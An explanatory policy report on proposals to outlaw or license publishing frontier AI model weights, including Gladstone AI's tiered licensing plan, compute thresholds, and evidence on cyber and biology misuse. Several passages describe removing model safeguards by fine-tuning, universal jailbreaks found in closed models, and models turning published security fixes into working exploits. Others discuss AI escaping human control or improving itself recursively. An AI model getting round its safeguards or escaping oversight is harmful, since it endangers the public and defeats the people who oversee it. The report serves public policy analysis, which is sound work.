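# Safety advocates' plans to outlaw or license the publication of frontier AI model weights

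## Model weights, open release and the kinds of legal control

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine what the model does. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Since 2023, several groups that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have proposed laws to restrict publishing the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Their main worry is that nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Some proposals would make publication a crime, some would require a government permit first, and some would prevent it through rules on training that hardly mention publication.

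### What a download adds

The customer of a hosted service has no access to the weights. She sends requests to the developer's computers, which run the model, and the developer can log the exchange, filter it or close her account. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden ordered, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, described how releasing the weights changes this.

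Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose), compress it or merge it with other models, all with far less money and skill than training a model from nothing. Hospitals can adapt a model to medical language this way, and malicious users can remove its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. NTIA acknowledges that users of hosted models also get around safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts or through the fine-tuning that some providers sell. But a provider can notice this and respond, while a publisher of weights cannot see what people do with them.

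A publisher cannot recall model weights after releasing them. A platform can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can pass it on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server that anyone could order shut down.

The downloader can also run the model on her own machines or on rented ones, so her data stays private from the developer, which therefore cannot oversee how she uses the model. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing weights. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, safeguards on frontier models blocked the security team's requests for help analysing the attack, and the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run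 on its own servers.

Some models that anyone may download need more hardware than most people have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and even the 1.4 terabytes left after heavy compression are far too much for a single consumer graphics card, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Amazon's Ergo is smaller, but its most compact version still needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent such hardware, but most individuals will use smaller models.

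Developers have some control over what a model can do before they release its weights. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to company figures in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released version still solves 81% of the problems in a hard in-house cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

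### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its code and training data are public. The term "open-source" traditionally requires more than public weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it. The weights matter most for a law about misuse, because they are enough to run and modify the model.

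Licences also differ. Moonshot lets people use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Shivam reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026) that Amazon's licence for Ergo allows modification and commercial use, subject to an acceptable use policy. Such terms do little to stop someone determined to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

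### Measuring a model by its training compute

A law against publishing "powerful" models must define which models it covers. Most drafters use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) performed in training. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies.

Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

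A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass through the model to work out how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set for its main reporting duty in 2023.

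Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters should be counted in the formula. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, so using the total would overstate the compute about 27 times. On the correct figure, a model of this shape would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after some 160 trillion tokens. The estimate also omits any training after the first long round. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by putting an existing model, K3, through a large further round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a statute has to specify whether the compute of both rounds counts.

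The main reason to regulate compute rather than capability is timing. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run in advance, and an official can check the figure against chips, electricity and bills, whereas capability tests need a finished model. NTIA saw a similar problem with restricting weights, since the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. More compute has also generally produced more capable models.

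Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because developers learn to do more with each operation. Amazon estimates that its Ergo model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2 Base, a 2025 model, on computer code kept out of training. Amazon was measuring its own product on only one kind of text, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a compute threshold set in 2025 could now let through models far stronger than its drafters had in mind, unless someone has the power to lower it.

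### Five legal tools

A prohibition forbids an act, and no official can grant an exception. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans certain systems that score people on their social behaviour. A permit rule forbids an act until an agency approves it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. A licensing regime is a system of law in which an agency grants such permits, sets conditions on them and can withdraw them.

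A duty to test or report leaves the act legal but adds requirements to it. Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above its threshold to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Civil liability applies after harm has occurred. For example, a carmaker whose brakes failed has to pay damages to the people injured. A criminal offence is punishable on conviction, and someone who wilfully breaks US export-control law can go to prison for up to twenty years.

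A bill usually combines several of these. If it forbids publication, a person who publishes anyway may face prison or a civil penalty, which is a fine or order that needs no criminal conviction. A headline about a "ban" can refer to any of these arrangements.

A bill can also prevent publication without mentioning it. Suppose a law requires a permit to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the agency refuses the permit, there are no weights to publish. If it grants the permit on condition that the developer monitor use and be able to shut the model down, the developer cannot publish the weights without breaking that condition, because it cannot monitor or shut down copies that other people run.

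Security rules can also effectively prohibit publication, depending on their wording. A duty to keep the weights inside a guarded facility rules out posting them online, but a duty to prevent "unauthorised" access may not, because a developer who posts the weights has arguably authorised everyone to access them. Executive Order 14110 was milder. It called for developers above its threshold to report how they protected their weights, but left them free to publish. Liability can also amount to a prohibition if a developer must pay for any harm that any downloader causes and no insurer will cover the risk.

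### The groups and their plans

Five organisations wrote the main proposals. Gladstone AI is a small American company that advises the US government on AI risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote model legislation, a complete draft bill that lawmakers can adopt or borrow from. ControlAI, a campaign organisation based in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. PauseAI is a protest movement that began in the Netherlands and calls for an international halt to training the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has argued since the 2000s that such systems could escape human control.

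- 2023: PauseAI publishes its proposal for a worldwide pause.
- March 2024: Gladstone AI's *Defense in Depth*, a report for the US State Department, becomes public.
- April 2024: the Center for AI Policy releases its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act.
- October 2024: ControlAI publishes *A Narrow Path*.
- 2025: the Center for AI Policy follows with a second permit bill, and ControlAI with its Direct Institutional Plan.
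- November 2025: MIRI researchers publish a draft international agreement on AI training and research.

The idea was still circulating in September 2026, when Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some safety experts expected a ban on open-weight models "before too long". Hedlin thinks a ban would be a big mistake and would rather the United States pay for safer open-weight models of its own.

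### The leading open-weight models at the end of 2026

Most of the models such laws would have to deal with are Chinese. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores models on a composite of tests, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, although its developer, Moonshot, had promised the weights but not yet released them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, also Chinese, led among the models whose weights were already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

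Western developers have since released open-weight models too. Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). In Amazon's own comparison, which leaves out DeepSeek, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on eight of nine public tests. Ergo leads on the ninth and on all three tests that Amazon built. The table shows one public test and one of Amazon's, both on software engineering, with two closed models for reference.

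| Model | Developer | Weights | DeepSWE (public test) | AI SWE (Amazon's private test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

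Chinese models also lead in downloads. They made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face (Hugging Face, 2026), and the Manhattan Institute puts the American share at 36.5%.

How far these models trail the closed frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. PYMNTS described the gap as narrowing in the week of the Kimi release, but Artificial Analysis had just reported that it had widened from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis had also just rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score rests on private tests or held-out answers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Amazon's figures also vary with the type of test. Kimi beats both closed models on the public test but falls more than 20 points behind them on the private one, which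 Amazon wrote. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, although Amazon had an interest in its own test.

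## Why some safety advocates want publication stopped, and how strong the argument is

People who want a law against publishing the strongest models mostly rely on one argument. It has four premises:

1. Some coming models could help a few people cause mass harm, for instance with an engineered disease or cyberattacks on essential services.
2. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.
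3. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
4. Defenders cannot adapt before attackers use the model.

If all four are true, legal controls have to apply before publication, because nobody can undo a release and defenders have no time to make up for it. Advocates who worry about superintelligence also fear that a model itself could escape human control. Switching off one company's computers would not stop such a model if thousands of people were running copies.

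### Could a coming model enable mass harm?

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks without human help. By September, people could download a model with similar abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai was also worried enough to announce that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios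 (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

It is less clear that this ability leads to mass harm. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model. A wave of disclosures of critical security flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely keeps his view but admits he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be too mild a word for a costly and turbulent period. The number of disclosed flaws cannot settle the question, because it also rises when defenders find and fix flaws.

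The fear of mass death rests mainly on biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting. But these models may still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

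In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of these, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 also had the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Four of the 77 with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

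This is evidence against the claim that language models had already turned beginners into capable virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be nothing, or more than a doubling.

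The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But it tested beginners, and a trained biologist may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. It also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a good deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Skill matters so much because the need for it has been the main protection. Nageswaran argues in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world* that most of the knowledge is already in books and papers, and that the difficulty of the work stopped people from using it. He thinks AI removes that difficulty, but in the trial it had not yet removed much of it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and fears superintelligence, also notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that bioterrorists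 have mostly been incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not acting for a state, the median number of deaths is zero.

Some harm from open-weight models is already well documented. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models, which run offline where nobody can moderate them. The harm is grave, but it comes from image generators, so a law that covers only the largest language models would do little about it.

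### Recall and safeguards

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled, but Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, disputes how much that matters. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that a company that hosts its model can cut off only its own customers, and he thinks the attackers people fear were never customers. This is a good reply when attackers already have another model of similar strength, but it is weaker during the months when an ability exists only in hosted models, because an attacker then has to become a customer, steal the weights or do without.

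Once a model's weights are public, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues note that further training can remove this safeguard, sometimes by accident. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

Closed models are not secure either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. xAI and Google can at least patch these flaws, but companies that host models may not monitor them closely. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used hosted copies of GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser, and no provider's safeguards stopped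 them, including those of Z.ai, the model's developer. Keeping weights private lets a developer act to prevent misuse, but a law meant to secure that benefit would also have to require the developer to act.

Developers could instead try to publish models that never learned the dangerous skill. Teaching a model a missing skill might be harder than removing its refusals. The results so far are modest. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the model's hacking ability intact.

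### How long defenders have

While the strongest capabilities exist only in closed models, a developer can offer them to defenders first. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

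AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find which earlier closed models performed about as well. One part of the test was 70 short tasks, with difficulty ranging from a technically minded beginner's level to that of someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

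In the other part, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gives this result less weight. The networks also had no defenders, so the scores do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

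The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability equal to Opus 4.6's. Later results do not show the lag steadily shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April. The estimate also does not cover biology or any other field outside cyber.

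Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in a few months, Fasano and colleagues report. But a fix protects users only once it reaches their machines, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In the Firefox experiments, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each, after more than $100,000 of preparatory work. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and they recommend that software makers deliver fixes faster.

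Restricting models can also hurt defenders. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that volunteer maintainers of open-source software miss bugs they could have found because they are outside the companies' early-access programmes, while well-connected attackers will get strong models anyway. After the July break-in, Hugging Face got help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, when hosted models refused. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, considers this overstated, according to The Next Web. The Hugging Face case is not enough to support Delangue's claim, since analysing an attack is easier than preventing one.

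The argument that defenders might be far too slow is most convincing in biology. Nageswaran, who thinks better defence is the right answer to most misuse of open-weight models, makes an exception for pathogens, because nobody can patch a virus that is already spreading. But nobody has shown that a model gives a beginner the skills to start an epidemic. This complicates the argument for stopping publication, because models have clearly acquired dangerous skills in hacking, where defenders can repair software.

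### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, objects that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk that its release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. If a model can explain how to carry out an attack but a search engine can too, publishing the model adds little danger, however alarming its answers look on their own.

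The biology trial makes a comparison of this kind, since everyone in it had the internet and only some had language models. But it measures what language models add to the internet. A law on publication needs to know what a new open-weight model adds to the open-weight models that people already have, as well as to the closed ones they can pay for. An American model weaker than GLM-5.3 might add almost nothing to an attacker's options, and a law that forbade it would still deprive its honest users. (Whether a ban could keep such files from attackers at all is a separate question.)

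The comparison can mislead if the baseline moves with every release. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would see no alarming increase and approve all ten, but the attack would end up 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely to succeed. Measuring from a fixed date would avoid this, though someone would have to choose the date.

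Advocates of a restriction respond that the rule must be in force before the first dangerous release, because by the time a published model has caused a catastrophe, it will already have been widely copied. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, although they propose release in stages according to demonstrated safety, not a ban. If a closed model reveals a new danger and an open-weight one follows four to seven months later, most legislatures could not pass a law in between.

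This is a good reason to have the legal power ready, but a weaker one for fixing a prohibition years ahead, because lawmakers still would not know which model will be the first dangerous one. An agency that can test a model and block its release would address the timing problem without forbidding harmless models, provided that it can tell them from dangerous ones.

Alexander thinks that waiting to ban publication is less dangerous than it looks. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that the first few deaths will frighten governments into a ban. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. His argument also holds only if the warning comes from a fairly weak model, because a ban passed afterwards could block that model's successors but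 couldn't recall weights already published.

### The dispute among people who fear superintelligence

According to Alexander, most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on banning open-weight models. A few have proposed policies that would be incompatible with open-weight AI, he writes, but they treat this as an unwanted side effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, is among the firmest critics of publishing frontier model weights. A section of his *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) is titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that no law can let anyone publish any open model unconditionally and also protect the public from catastrophe, and that an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch. Both points are hard to deny. They show that a serious law must be able to stop some releases, but not that it should stop the models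 available today.

Alexander himself is neutral, partly because his picture of AI has changed. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, he imagined that anyone with the right algorithm could run their own frontier laboratory. Building the strongest AI has since turned out to take enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but cannot easily improve on it. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones. If their developers learn to make them safe, closed models could help people prepare for dangerous open ones. He also thinks that campaigning for a ban now would use up all of safety advocates' political goodwill and still fail.

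danielms (2026) argues more directly against a ban in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors until nobody can contain them. He expects this to begin inside the leading laboratories, because current open-weight models are not intelligent enough and cannot work independently for long enough, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power. To prevent it, he wants to stop frontier development, which he argues does not require banning open-weight models.

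His employer has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds up reasonably well for loss of control, at least while open-weight models remain behind closed ones. It is much weaker for misuse. If only the leading laboratories stopped tomorrow, open-weight developers could still match the hacking abilities that closed models already have, perhaps within months.

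## Gladstone AI's 2024 proposal to outlaw publishing powerful models

Gladstone AI's plan, which addresses both misuse and loss of control, began as a government contract. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run the company, had been briefing American officials on AI risk since 2021. According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the danger was serious but thought it was another department's job. The brothers eventually interested the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles nuclear, chemical and biological risks. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a company of four people, won the $250,000 contract.

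*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials and staff of cloud companies and the leading AI developers. Mark Beall had worked at the Defense Department. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris describes workshops where the government's experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for flaws in the recommendations.

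Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. A notice on the first page states that the authors' views are not those of the State Department or the US government, which had paid for the report. The State Department did not answer Time's requests for comment.

### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues divide the plan into five "lines of effort". Under the first, the president's administration would, within one to three years, set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them and tighten controls on the supply chain, including exports. The second would prepare the government for AI emergencies through training, warning indicators and contingency plans. The third would fund safety research and develop technical standards.

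Under the fourth line, Congress would pass permanent laws, which would determine most of the plan's effect on published weights. These laws would create the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), an agency with power to make rules and to license the development and deployment of advanced AI. They would also set new rules on civil and criminal liability. The fifth line would extend the safeguards abroad through international law, an agency to check compliance, and joint control of the AI supply chain with allies.

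Harris and colleagues present the fourth line as a foundation for safety four or more years ahead, but it might have affected developers sooner. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed the full document in *On the Gladstone Report* and found that the interim rules were meant to be mostly the same system. Harris and colleagues listed four existing laws that might give the president the authority, including the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. They acknowledged that these laws might not apply, but if one did, an administration could have restricted the release of powerful models without waiting for Congress.

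FAISA would use two main limits on training compute, according to Time. A developer would need permission to train a model above the lower limit, and again to deploy it. Training a model above the higher limit would be illegal. The agency could raise the higher limit once developers had shown that the strongest existing models were safe, and could lower it if someone discovered dangerous abilities in them.

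### Breakout time and the example tiers

Harris and colleagues borrow an idea from nuclear arms control to work out where such limits might go. They define a "breakout timeline" as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that matches the state of the art. In their worked example, they aim for a breakout timeline of 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A longer timeline gives a government more time to notice a dangerous project and respond.

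The basic calculation is a division:

breakout time ≈ training compute needed ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

Here is an example with round numbers, which are not Gladstone's. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose an unlicensed group has 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips do 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the group would need about 18 months to match GPT-4's training. If researchers then discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the compute, the group would need less than two months, with no additional chips.

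Published weights defeat this kind of planning because a group that can download a model as good as GPT-4 does not have to train one. Its breakout time is the time the download takes. A regulator concerned about breakout time therefore has to consider publication too, even for groups that could never have afforded the chips to train such a model.

The example regime sorts models into four tiers, which the table presents following Mowshowitz's account. He inferred the treatment of open weights from each tier's duties, and the compute figures for the named models are outside estimates.

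| Tier | Training compute in the example | Treatment | Models in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10²³ FLOP | publishing weights presumably allowed | |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | developer must test the model on MMLU; unclear where publication stops being allowed | |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or a score of 70% on MMLU | developer must protect the weights, so presumably no publication | GPT-3.5 |
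| 4 | 10²⁵ FLOP and above | too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. A model that scored 70% would move up to Tier 3 even if its training compute alone put it in Tier 2. Using the exam score partly makes up for training compute being a weak measure of capability.

But the test is easy to cheat. Gladstone itself advised regulators not to rely on safety tests, according to The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models*, because developers who know the questions can make superficial changes to a model so that it passes. MMLU's questions are public, and a developer hoping to stay in Tier 2 would only need a low score, which is easier to produce than a high one. The second trigger would catch an honest developer whose model turned out better than expected, but it would do much less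 to stop one who knew the threshold and wanted to publish.

### Liability, felonies and emergency powers

Gladstone AI thought that if a criminal used an open model to do harm, existing law might give the victims no way to hold its developer responsible. The fourth line of effort in its plan would therefore give developers a duty of care. According to Mowshowitz, they would have to prevent inadvertent harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's, safeguard the weights of advanced models and maintain security against unauthorised use.

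He reads this as strict liability combined with a ban on open weights. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful, which a duty of care usually does not. As with other security rules, the effect on publication would depend on whether "safeguarding" weights means keeping them secret or only protecting them from thieves.

A developer could also choose to enter Tier 3, accepting its duties in return for protection against strict liability. Mowshowitz suggests that this option could replace very low compute thresholds. Each developer would judge whether its own model was dangerous and pay for the harm if it was wrong. This would spare publishers of harmless models much paperwork, but it works poorly for the disasters Gladstone feared. A small company cannot pay for the damage from an epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it cautious enough. Compulsory insurance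 might help, but Mowshowitz notes that the plan does not mention it.

Gladstone proposed making the most serious violations felonies. Mowshowitz agrees that ignoring a direct order to stop should be a felony, given what is at stake, but worries that an offence of breaching "the conditions" is too vague. He thinks the list as a whole is too aggressive and needs careful drafting.

The emergency powers would let officials suspend licences, order a company to halt particular capabilities or take precautions and, in extreme cases, impose a general moratorium. A company could later sue for its losses if events did not justify the order. These powers are useful against a model on its developer's own servers but come too late for one whose weights are public, because the people running the copies have no licence to suspend.

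Gladstone also wanted controls on publishing research. FAISA could explore blocking papers on more efficient training methods because, as the breakout calculation shows, a tenfold improvement in method would help an unlicensed group as much as ten times the chips. Much of this research happens outside the big companies. Gladstone's examples included FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model, and AutoGPT, a program that lets a model work through a task in steps without supervision. According to Time, Gladstone conceded that such controls could hurt American industry and might prove unworkable. Mowshowitz, who supports licensing, thought the controls went too far.

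### What the plan said about weights

The press described the proposal on weights in stronger terms as the story spread. Time first wrote that the report recommended authorities "urgently" consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models, and that violations might carry jail time. Time quoted "urgently" from Gladstone, but "consider outlawing" is Time's paraphrase. Later in the article, Time says the report recommends outlawing the open-sourcing of advanced weights. The Decoder, working partly from Time's article, used the headline "Banning open source AI models", which omits both the word "consider" and the limit to powerful models.

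The proposal to outlaw publishing weights was real, but it does not appear in the executive summary, so readers who check these accounts there may suspect that the journalists exaggerated. In the summary, Harris and colleagues come closest to it when they warn that advanced AI spreads easily, above all when developers release their models openly. Edouard Harris defended the proposal to Time, calling it "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and explaining that he and his coauthors had spent a long time looking for alternatives.

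Under the proposal's tiers and penalties, publishing weights could lead to prison even without a separate crime of publication. A Tier 3 developer must protect its weights. If its licence includes that duty, publishing them breaches the licence conditions, which can be a felony. Mowshowitz likewise concluded that a duty to stop others stealing the weights would imply a duty not to publish them. He inferred that open weights were "presumably" not allowed in Tier 3.

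An agency could change the conditions it attaches to a licence, for instance for a model that has proved safe. If Congress instead made it a crime to publish models above a fixed threshold, only Congress could make exceptions, unless it also gave the agency that power. Time's wording fits a separate crime that lawmakers should consider, while the tiers describe a restriction that an agency could adjust. Calling the whole plan a ban on open-source AI is misleading because models in the lowest tier would stay unrestricted, but the description is close to accurate for models near the frontier.

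In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Edouard Harris acknowledged that open models help safety research but argued that the risks outweigh the benefits as models grow stronger. He wanted early, though not necessarily permanent, controls and a way to find out how dangerous someone could make an open model, so that developers could keep publishing stronger ones safely. He said nobody yet knew how to find that out. An agency that required such evidence before allowing publication would therefore have had to refuse every applicant at first.

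Gladstone's main reasons were that nobody can recall published weights and, as it told Time, that users can easily and cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Good results from tests of a hosted model therefore give little assurance about the same model after release. If someone turns a released model into a weapon, Edouard Harris told VentureBeat, "you just take the damage". Gladstone did not think controls on distributing or using open models after release would work, which left only controls before publication.

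Mowshowitz adds an argument aimed at people who dislike heavy regulation. If dangerous models spread freely, a government that later wants to contain them must supervise every device able to run or fine-tune one, whereas licensing a few large developers intrudes on far fewer people. This argument is strong if dangerous models would otherwise come only from those few developers, but weaker if developers in other countries publish similar models anyway, because the government then needs the intrusive controls as well or must do without them.

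### The dispute over the thresholds

Mowshowitz thought the structure sound. He could hardly imagine a sensible system without tiers, and he praised Gladstone for offering a concrete and detailed plan, but he objected to the numbers. The example ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which customers had been using for a year. Taken literally, it would have forbidden developing models that already existed. Time had described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which would have left the frontier where it was. The two accounts may rest on different estimates, since OpenAI has not published its figure.

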